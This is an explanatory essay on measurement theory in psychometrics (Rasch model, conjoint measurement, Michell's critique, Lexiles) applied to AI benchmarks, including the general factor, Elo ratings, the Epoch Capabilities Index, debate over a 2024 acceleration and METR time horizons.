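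### Putting people and questions on one line

An IQ compares a person with other people of the same age, so it doesn't indicate which problems that person can solve. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates people's abilities and questions' difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960:

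P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, and e is about 2.718. A question's difficulty is the ability at which someone has an even chance of solving it. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The unit is called a logit. The percentages rise by unequal amounts, but each extra logit multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, giving 0.37, 1, 2.7 and 7.4.

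Unusually, the Rasch model makes the ratio of two people's odds of solving a question the same for every question. Suppose Anna's ability is one logit higher than Ben's. On a question of difficulty *d*, her odds are e^(Anna − *d*) and his are e^(Ben − *d*). The *d* cancels in the ratio, which leaves e^(Anna − Ben), or about 2.7, even for questions not yet written. Among questions that exactly one of them solves, Anna should be the solver 73 per cent of the time, whichever questions are on the test. One can check this in the way Regnault checked thermometers, by splitting a test into an easy half and a hard half and seeing whether both halves give the same differences in ability between the same people.

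The cancellation works only if success rises equally steeply with ability on every question. Real questions vary in steepness, so many testing programmes use a model with a second parameter, a slope, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. On a question with slope 2, Anna's odds are 7.4 times Ben's, and on one with slope 0.5 they are about 1.6 times his, so the size of her advantage depends on the mix of questions.

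Giving each question its own slope usually improves the fit to real answers, but even the order of difficulty can then differ from person to person. For example, if one question has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 2, the second is harder for someone with an ability of −1, who solves the first 27 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. It is easier for someone with an ability of 2, who solves them 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

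Equal steps in logits multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, but they aren't necessarily equal amounts of ability. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, rewrites the Rasch model by replacing each ability and difficulty with e raised to that power. The chance of success then depends on the ratio of the new numbers instead of the difference between the old ones, and every prediction stays the same. But people at 0, 1 and 2 logits are now at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is nearly three times as large as the first. Thomson had the same choice between his 1848 and 1854 temperature scales.

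### Can order alone reveal a quantity?

In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions an attribute must meet to be a quantity rather than only a ranking. Among other things, if one level is greater than another, some third level must make up the difference, and levels must add up to the same total in any order. We can see that lengths meet these conditions by joining rods end to end. There seemed to be no way to check whether abilities do too until the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published their theory of additive conjoint measurement in 1964.

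They considered two properties that jointly affect a third, as the temperature and pressure of a gas affect its volume. They proved that if the order of the volumes meets certain conditions, one can construct equal-interval scales for temperature and pressure without joining anything end to end or first having a scale for volume. For a test, the two properties are people's ability and the easiness of the questions, and the third is the success rate.

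The simplest condition is that a more able group does better on every question, and that every group does better on an easier question. A ranking can satisfy this. Double cancellation is more demanding. Here is a table of success rates that passes it:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| Middle group | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Weak group | 50% | 27% | 12% |

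The strong group does better on the medium question (80) than the middle group does on the easy one (77), so the step from middle to strong more than offsets the step from easy to medium. The middle group does better on the hard question (31) than the weak group does on the medium one (27), so the step from weak to middle more than offsets the step from medium to hard. If ability and difficulty are quantities that can be added, the two steps from weak to strong must together more than offset the two steps from easy to hard. The strong group should therefore do better on the hard question than the weak group does on the easy one, and it does (60 to 50).

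Now change a single number:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 92% | 80% | **45%** |
| Middle group | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Weak group | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Every row and column is still in the right order, so the table is a valid ranking of groups and questions. But 45 is less than 50, which means that two steps in ability, each of which outweighed one step in difficulty, don't together outweigh the two steps in difficulty. That cannot happen with amounts that add. Stretching or squeezing the percentages doesn't remove the contradiction, because the contradiction depends only on their order.

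A failure like this could mean that ability is only a ranking, that the hard question requires some other skill, or that the groups were too small for reliable percentages. A pass is also limited evidence that ability is a quantity, because double cancellation is only the first of an endless series of such conditions, and a finite table can test only a few. According to the article on conjoint measurement at Knowledge (XXG), in one application with six stimuli, a random order would have satisfied double cancellation about 59 per cent of the time. Michell adds that only comparisons like those above, between abler people on harder questions and less able people on easier ones, provide any evidence about whether ability is a quantity. All other comparisons would also hold if ability were only a ranking.

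In *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement*, a contribution to an online debate on measurement, Guenter (2011) argues that conjoint measurement is superfluous. He says that passing its tests does not produce a measurement, because someone still has to construct a series of equally spaced standards, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the tests. This fairly describes how physicists got their units, but it is less helpful to psychologists, who don't know how to construct such standards and would like some evidence that they could exist.

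### The charge of pathological science

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that other psychologists never looked for that evidence. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) called psychometrics, the field that designs and analyses mental tests, a pathological science. He argued that its practitioners had accepted, without serious testing, the hypothesis that abilities, personality traits and attitudes are quantities, and had then ignored or disguised their failure to test it.

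He blames Stevens's definition for making the question seem unnecessary, and he thinks psychologists had reasons to welcome that definition. They wanted psychology to be accepted as a science when people thought science meant measurement, and after the Second World War they were competing for research grants with fields that did measure. A motive isn't evidence of a mistake, so the accusation depends on what psychometricians did or failed to do.

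Michell also has a technical argument, known as the Rasch paradox. A person's performance on a question can be modelled as their ability plus a random boost or setback from luck, fatigue or distraction. They succeed when the total exceeds the question's difficulty. If the random part has a particular bell-like distribution, this is the Rasch model. At the usual level of noise, people whose abilities are one and two logits above a question's difficulty succeed 73 and 88 per cent of the time, and the difference between those rates shows how far apart their abilities are.

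Suppose an examiner then improves the testing conditions until only a tenth of the noise remains. Both people now succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. With no noise at all, everyone above a question's difficulty always solves it and everyone below always fails. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, and it shows only the order of people and questions. In other sciences, removing error makes measurements more precise, but here it destroys the intervals. Michell compares the intervals to planets that an astronomer can see around a star only when there is haze.

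### How good are the replies?

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede that psychologists often add up item scores and call the sum a measurement without justification. They also accept the criticism of classical test theory, the older approach, which defines a person's true score as the average over an infinite number of imagined retests. No observation could refute that definition.

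They defend item response theory on the grounds that researchers routinely test its models and often reject them. Each test covers several assumptions at once, such as that a single ability is at work, that the curves have a certain shape and that the ability is a quantity, but scientists in every field have this problem. The Rasch model is also close to conjoint measurement, since ability and difficulty have separate effects that add up, though it allows for error and Luce and Tukey's theory did not. A later paper, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), grants that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically give a conjoint scale, but maintains that it could in principle.

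Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered by looking at what psychometricians do when a model fails. The six textbooks he examined list many possible causes, such as a second ability or unequal slopes, but never the possibility that the ability is not a quantity. Test makers also discard questions that fit badly, and almost any model will fit once enough questions are removed. This is the most damaging part of his case, because a good fit is weak evidence for a hypothesis that researchers would have kept even if the fit had been bad.

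He is less convincing when he cites data that fit the Rasch model even though the questions came from Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which describes only an order of stages. The abilities tested could still be quantities, even if the theory describes only their order. The example does show that a good fit can't establish whether an ability is a quantity or only a ranking, because it is compatible with both.

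Borsboom and Mellenbergh have a stronger reply to the demand for cancellation tests. They argue that even if intelligence exists and is a quantity, the chance of a correct answer need not rise with it at the same slope for every question. A question that clever people tend to overcomplicate could violate double cancellation and still be informative about intelligence, so the failure would be due to the question. This reply leaves open the possibility that ability is a quantity, but it also removes one of the few ways to test whether it is.

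Psychometricians still disagree about the Rasch paradox. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) argues against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma that the paradox is genuine. But it doesn't prove that ability is only a ranking, as an analogy with two-pan kitchen scales shows. If the scales are perfectly steady, they show only which pan is heavier. If they tremble at random, a one-gram difference will tip them the right way more often than a half-gram difference, so the frequencies carry information about amounts. Stopping the trembling removes that information, but the weights still differ by definite amounts.

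We can confirm the amounts for weights by putting two half-gram weights in one pan and a gram in the other, but for abilities we have only the trembling, and we must assume that it has the same size and shape for weak and strong people. Michell is right that the intervals come from this assumption. Mike Linacre, who defends Rasch's approach, replied in an exchange with Ward that the model needs only an ordinal attribute to start from. That may be true of the calculation, but it amounts to admitting that the equal intervals come from the model.

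In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, the philosopher David Sherry argues that the history of how temperature became a quantity is a better guide for psychologists than the axioms of measurement theory. Investigators came to trust degrees because the laws that used them worked, without ever running cancellation tests on thermometers. Sherry left psychologists to decide whether comparing their own achievements with Joseph Black's was encouraging or discouraging.

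Michell answers that temperature's success doesn't show that everything with degrees is a quantity. He later argued that psychological attributes cannot be quantities, because the steps between their levels differ in kind. Larroulet Philippi illustrates the idea with depression. One patient may be more depressed than another because of greater anxiety, while a third is worse still because of suicidal thoughts. On Michell's view, these two steps are no more comparable than a length and a duration. Larroulet Philippi replies that optimists needn't accept this description of the attribute. Animals can be fitter because of longer legs or better eyesight, but few biologists would conclude that fitness cannot be a quantity.

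So the argument that abilities could never be quantities fails, but there is still no evidence that they are. Black could show that a degree made a difference to something other than a thermometer, namely how much ice a warm body melted. A comparable finding about ability would be that an extra logit reduces something other than test errors by the same amount, whether a person starts near the bottom of the scale or near the top. The psychometrician Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, conceded in 2006 that for such attributes "there is no natural metric". Until someone finds one, it is safer to conclude that tests rank people, often reliably, and that the distances between people depend on the statistical model.

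### Do children drift apart as they grow?

That dependence affects school testing. A ten-year-old takes harder tests than an eight-year-old, so anyone who wants to follow a child's progress must first put the scores from different tests on one scale. Publishers usually do this by giving some of the same questions to neighbouring year groups.

In the 1920s, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised a method that assumes ability follows a bell curve in every year group. Suppose younger and older children answer the same two questions. If 50 per cent of the younger children solve the first and 16 per cent solve the second, the questions are one standard deviation apart on that group's bell curve. If 69 and 50 per cent of the older children solve them, the questions are only half a standard deviation apart on theirs. The distance between the questions must be the same for both groups,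 so the method implies that the older children's abilities are twice as spread out. Instead of assuming that ability follows a bell curve, item response theory assumes a particular relationship between ability and the chance of a correct answer, which can lead to a different result.

In the early 1980s the publisher of the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills, a set of tests for American schools, switched from Thurstone's method to item response theory. Children's scores had spread out from grade to grade on the old scale, but they drew closer together on the new one. Critics found this hard to believe because teachers generally see fast and slow learners drift apart, though the teachers had no scale with equal intervals either.

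Suppose that over several years a weaker pupil goes from 0 to 2 logits on the Rasch scale and a stronger one from 1 to 2.8, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. On Michell's rewritten version of the scale, the weaker pupil goes from 1 to 7.4 and the stronger from 2.7 to 16.4, so the gap grows from 1.7 to about 9. Both versions predict exactly the same answers to every question. Whether a study finds that poorer children are falling behind or catching up may therefore depend on which version it uses.

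Some findings hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. One is that a weaker pupil has overtaken a stronger one. Another is a time lag, such as a child reading at ten as well as a classmate did at eight. Finding this lag requires only matching two equal scores, and the lag is measured in years.

### A thermometer for reading

The Lexile scale, which many American schools use to match children with books, is an ambitious attempt to give a mental ability a unit. Its makers, led by the psychometrician Jack Stenner, compare it to a thermometer. The scale rates both readers and texts. A computer calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, and a test measures the child's reading ability. When the two numbers match, the child should understand about 75 per cent of the text. The forecast rises to 90 per cent for a text 250 units easier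 and falls to 50 per cent for one 250 units harder.

The Lexile scale, like Celsius, has two fixed points. Its makers assigned 200 to a set of first reading books and 1,200 to an encyclopedia, and defined one Lexile as a thousandth of the difference. Unlike most test makers, they also have a theory of what makes one item harder than another, so they can predict a text's difficulty before any child has read it and then check the prediction.

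Stenner and his colleagues expect the remaining doubts to fade with further work because, they write, "in no case" was an attribute "born quantitative". But fixed points alone don't make the steps between them equal, as the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers showed. The equal spacing of Lexiles comes from the Rasch model. The formula for texts is also limited, because chopping long sentences into short ones lowers a text's number whether or not the text becomes easier to understand.

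The Australian psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon tested the spacing by checking reading data against the cancellation conditions. According to the Knowledge (XXG) article, the data satisfied the conditions only when he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the questions' Lexile difficulties.

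## Do benchmark scores add up to one measurable capability?

The Lexile scale measures one skill, reading. A scale of general AI capability would have to cover programming, mathematics, translation and many other skills, yet give each system a single score. That makes sense only if systems that are better at one skill tend to be better at the others.

### The general factor in people and models

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called *g*. To measure the strength of such a factor, researchers find the weighted total of all the test scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. With five tests, the best total would capture a fifth of the variation if the scores were uncorrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.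 In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

That paper also estimated the share for language models, as did Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one factor |
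|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The statistical methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, and the highest comes from the smallest sample. It also depends on which five benchmarks went in. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.)

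The factor may look stronger in models than in people partly because models differ so much in size. If a researcher tested children aged five to fifteen as one group, their vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing distance would all correlate strongly, because all three improve with age. That wouldn't show that throwing and arithmetic draw on the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that model size, measured by number of parameters, explained about 25 per cent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Most of the variation must therefore come from something else, such as better data or training methods.

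A single factor also describes the models less neatly than the percentages suggest. Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor alone fit poorly, and they had to add a narrower one covering knowledge, reading and writing. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), separated comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so these abilities were related but far from identical.

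A strong common factor might mean that models have something like general intelligence, or only that the benchmarks overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its 75 per cent figure partly as a criticism of current testing, since ten benchmarks that measure much the same thing give less information than ten that measure different things.

The general factor has no unit either. Like an IQ, a factor score only compares a model with the others in the sample. If a researcher drops the fifty weakest models, the scores of the remaining models change even though the models themselves are the same.

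### Better at what?

Averages can hide differences between skills. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering alongside its general one, and adjusts them all to the same overall level. On the general index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A company that needs a model only for software engineering would have reason to choose Fable 5.1 despite its lower general score.

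Some differences don't show up in benchmarks at all. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a later version of Astra, released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it concerns a skill that most benchmarks don't test, because they state the problem clearly.

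A capability score depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets, whereas a bath has the same temperature whatever it is used for. Fable does well if half the tasks are programming problems, and Astra does well if half are mathematics. No property of the models determines the right mix of tasks.

It is also not obvious which system a capability score describes. A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model may complete a task in one harness and fail it in another. The score therefore describes the model and harness together, and perhaps a whole group of models if people use them as a group.

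Unlike temperature, ability also has to be defined together with task difficulty. Nobody can tell what a model with an ability of 150 can do until someone has put tasks on the same scale. The most successful way of doing this comes from chess.

### What a winning record measures

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simple model of contests. Each player has a strength S, and the chance that A beats B is

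P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A beats B in three games out of four, so A's odds are 3 to 1. If B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, the model predicts that A has odds of 6 to 1 against C, which anyone can check by having A and C play. The prediction fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

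Where the model holds, strength is on a ratio scale. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength never wins. The Elo ratings used in chess put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, which, like degrees Celsius, has no true zero. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of their games, leaving draws aside, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

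AI leaderboards such as LMArena apply this to language models. Users see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A benchmark can work the same way if each question counts as an opponent that the model either beats or loses to, which is the Rasch model again. If a model solves 80 per cent of a set of equally hard questions, its odds of solving each one are 4 to 1. A model that solves half has even odds, so the first is four times as strong on those questions.

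But the measured difference in strength between two players depends on the rules of the contest as well as on the players. Suppose Anna wins 60 per cent of her chess games against Ben. That puts her about 70 Elo points above him. If they instead play matches in which the first to win three games wins, she will win about 68 per cent of the matches. A rating based on matches would put her 133 points ahead, although neither of them plays any better than before. The gap is larger because luck matters less in a longer contest.

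The best chess programs make so few mistakes that they nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore have them start from positions that already favour one side, which spreads out the ratings by producing more wins and losses.

None of this matters much if the aim is to predict who will win. Being good at chess mostly means winning games, so a player's rating and ability are close to the same thing. For most work people want from AI, rating and ability are different. If attentive readers choose one translation over another nine times in ten, its odds are 9 to 1, but it may be only slightly better, with a few smoother sentences that every reader noticed. A publisher deciding what to pay would want to know how much better it is, which the votes don't measure.

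### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Votes and games need opponents to meet. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses benchmark scores that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, in a project that Google DeepMind funded:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The link function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Here it is the logistic curve, as in the Rasch model, but applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

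The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

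*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that test designers partly choose the slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a thousand questions of nearly equal difficulty is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level, but useless for models far above or below it. Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty lets the benchmark cover a wider range of models, but leaves fewer questions, and therefore more noise, at each level.

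Most models have never taken most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method fills the gaps by using models that took more than one test. Suppose an old model scores 60 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 60 per cent on a hard benchmark. These scores alone don't show how far apart the two models are. But suppose a third model scores 90 per cent on the easy benchmark and 20 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the logistic curve puts the third model 1.8 units above the old one and 1.8 units below the new one. The new model is then 3.6 units above the old one, although they never took the same test.

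Real scores don't fit exactly, so a computer searches for the closest fit. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a newer version that gives a range of plausible values for each model, which makes the uncertainty easier to judge.

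Capability and difficulty affect a prediction only through their difference, C − D, so predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if we double them all and halve every slope. Someone therefore has to pick a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water did for Celsius. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

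The number 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other models or benchmark results. For example, Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini at about 142. That version scored 78 per cent on a mock qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath problems.

### How much weight can the index bear?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, but they used one to see how far the simplest approach would go. Their index explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the statistical model a hundred times, the estimated annual rise in the best models' capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of cases, close to the main estimate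 of 0.55.

The errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham found that two factors explained most of the variation in nearly the same data. One was roughly general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

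Treating each benchmark as one item is another limitation. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters them separately, those questions count twice, although the evidence is the same. The choice of benchmarks also favours mathematics and reasoning, which are easy to score automatically. A model that excels in a field with few tests will get a low value.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. This caution is sensible, but it does not explain why each index point should represent an equal step in anything.

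### Where the equal intervals come from

The sizes of the capability gaps between models depend largely on the link function, the curve that relates capability to score. If three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts them at about 0, 2.0 and 3.9 units, so the two steps are nearly equal. A clipped linear function, on which the score rises in a straight line with capability between limits of 0 and 100 per cent, makes the first step almost four times as large as the second (38 points against 10).

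Ho and colleagues fitted both functions to the real data. The logistic function explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the clipped linear function 86.8 per cent, but another standard criterion slightly favoured the logistic, so the data gave no good reason to prefer either.

In practice, the choice affects the overall trend less than this example suggests. The logistic curve is nearly straight between about 25 and 75 per cent, so the two functions agree there, and a model that scores 98 per cent on an easy benchmark will usually have a middling score on a harder one. One critic replaced every model's ECI with its rank, which discards the intervals between models. The ranks and the original values had a correlation of about 0.97, and their plots looked much the same.

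That result is only partly reassuring, because a ranking is a poor measure of progress. If a company splits one large improvement into ten small releases, the best model climbs ten places instead of one in the same time. The index could share some of this weakness, since researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. When models improve quickly, researchers write harder tests, and the data then reflect changes in both the models and the tests.

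The fit separates the two by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without this assumption, the intervals between models are no longer fixed, because anyone can stretch the capability scale unevenly, as Michell stretched the Rasch scale, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score stays the same, but steady growth can become exponential. Methods that let each benchmark have its own rising curve, such as Mokken scaling, recover only the order of the models.

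Real benchmarks don't all have the same curve. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25 per cent on average, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100. Adjusting the curve's floor and ceiling helps in these cases, but scores on a programming test and a geography test still need not rise with ability in the same way.

Even so, physicists chose absolute temperature over its logarithm because it made their laws simpler, and a defender of the index could make the same argument. If forty varied benchmarks all followed logistic curves on one axis, and on no other, there would be good reason to treat that axis as the natural one. Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess rating officials replaced an earlier bell-curve formula with the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve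 predicted. For AI benchmarks, though, the logistic and clipped linear functions differ most near 0 and 100 per cent, where the results are too noisy to show which is better.

People's impressions don't settle the question either. In the original fit, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had felt that the later step was smaller. Epoch's researchers suggested that sparse data on early models had distorted the estimate, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second step less noticeable. Both explanations are plausible, but the users may also have been right. Checking would require an independent way to measure the two gaps, just as Joseph Black compared amounts of heat by melting ice.

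### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over intervals affects claims that AI progress has sped up. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities, the break between them fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later attributed the faster pace to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best models' scores have risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

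Critics offer another explanation, that at least part of the acceleration might come from the tests. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks reasoning models do best. A critic who reran Epoch's published code found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The difference grew when he removed the penalty that keeps the slopes from becoming extreme.

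Steeper slopes alone would not make progress look faster. From ECI 140 to 150, a model's expected score rises by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, but the fit accounts for the difference in slope and counts both gains as 10 points of capability. This adjustment works if enough models have taken both tests and the curves have the assumed shape.

A change in the mix of skills that benchmarks test is harder to correct for. For example, models' knowledge might improve by 3 units a year and their reasoning by 1 until 2024, when the rates swap. With equal weight on both skills, progress is 2 units a year throughout. But if the old benchmarks test both skills equally and the new ones test only reasoning, measured progress rises from 2 units a year to 3. Reasoning did accelerate in this example, but general capability accelerated only if reasoning is given more weight than knowledge.

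The critic calls his evidence far from conclusive, with good reason. He chose the start of 2024 as a convenient dividing line and had to look up some of the release dates himself. The newer benchmarks may distinguish between models better, in which case the fit is correcting for this as intended. Older ones may have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data find them too easy, leaving few scores in the middle of the curve. He also didn't refit the index on old and new benchmarks separately, because the smaller datasets might be too noisy to show a real acceleration.

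Epoch looked for the same change of pace in other measures and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues note that the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

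The three measures overlap a good deal, so their agreement is not the strong evidence it would be if they had as little in common as Pouillet's air and alcohol thermometers and his thermocouple. The mathematics set contains only one benchmark from before 2024, whose slope is 30 to 40 per cent lower than the later ones', and the time horizon also combines easier and harder groups of tasks from different sources. WeirdML uses the same problems for every model, so its composition can't have changed, but one noisy benchmark with a shallow slope could easily fail to show a real acceleration.

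The statistical test is also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag changes for closer study. On the real data, the estimated acceleration was by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. The estimated change also came about five months before the first reasoning models, which counts against the view that those models caused it, but an estimate based on so few frontier models could easily be off by some months.

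The evidence supports a real and fairly large improvement on reasoning tasks starting in 2024. The claim that general capability began to rise almost twice as fast needs more support, because it depends on the mix of tests as well as the shape of the curve. Researchers could check it by running a fixed set of old and new benchmarks on models from before and after the change, then comparing the trend on each half of the set. Ho and colleagues' random selections tested whether the average rate of progress was stable, but not whether that rate changed in 2024.

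### Asking narrower questions

Some critics conclude that people should stop asking how capable AI is in general and ask instead whether a model can do a particular thing, how reliably and at what cost. They would answer in whatever units suit the question. The newsletter in which Bogaart and colleagues reported the ECI record of 174 gives an example. GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Dollars are a ratio scale, and a browser maker can compare that figure with the cost of sending out fixes sooner.

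According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), some researchers have always hoped to measure general cognitive ability, but benchmark builders historically wanted to show how well systems performed in practical applications. On this reading, problems arose when others treated the results as measurements of something broader.

For questions about AI as a whole, a deflationist might look at wages, unemployment or what customers will pay. If unemployment doubles, we can see why it matters without converting the figure into another quantity. But prices also depend on many things besides capability. The cost of a browser attack might fall from $1,000 to $100 because models improved, chips became cheaper or two companies were competing for customers.

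The most radical version, which holds that "general capability" has no meaning beyond the particular measures, is too strong. If someone measured cooks by dishes produced per hour, most people could tell that this was a bad measure without having a better one. They could not do so if "good cook" had no meaning beyond such measures. People can likewise roughly rank AI models, and some of the gaps between them, while doubting every published interval.

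Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and each measures something better defined than general capability. This reduces the problem of uneven skills, but the indexes still use the same kind of curve, so the intervals on their scales have no firmer basis.

Giving up the general index altogether would have drawbacks. Models usually reach the ceiling of an individual benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a record that spans many generations of models has to join different tests. The general factor also helps predict performance on untested tasks, because a model that does well on twenty benchmarks will probably do well on the next one. Incidents and economic statistics often arrive too late to serve as a warning. A list of concrete questions covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and an unexpected rise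 in a general index can give testers a reason to look for abilities that are not on the list.

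## Does the length of tasks give capability a natural unit?

Minutes are a familiar unit, whereas points on a capability index have no meaning outside that index. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

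### How METR times people and models

The suite that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few minutes, such as looking up a fact, while others can take many hours, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault. Each task is self-contained, and a program checks the result.

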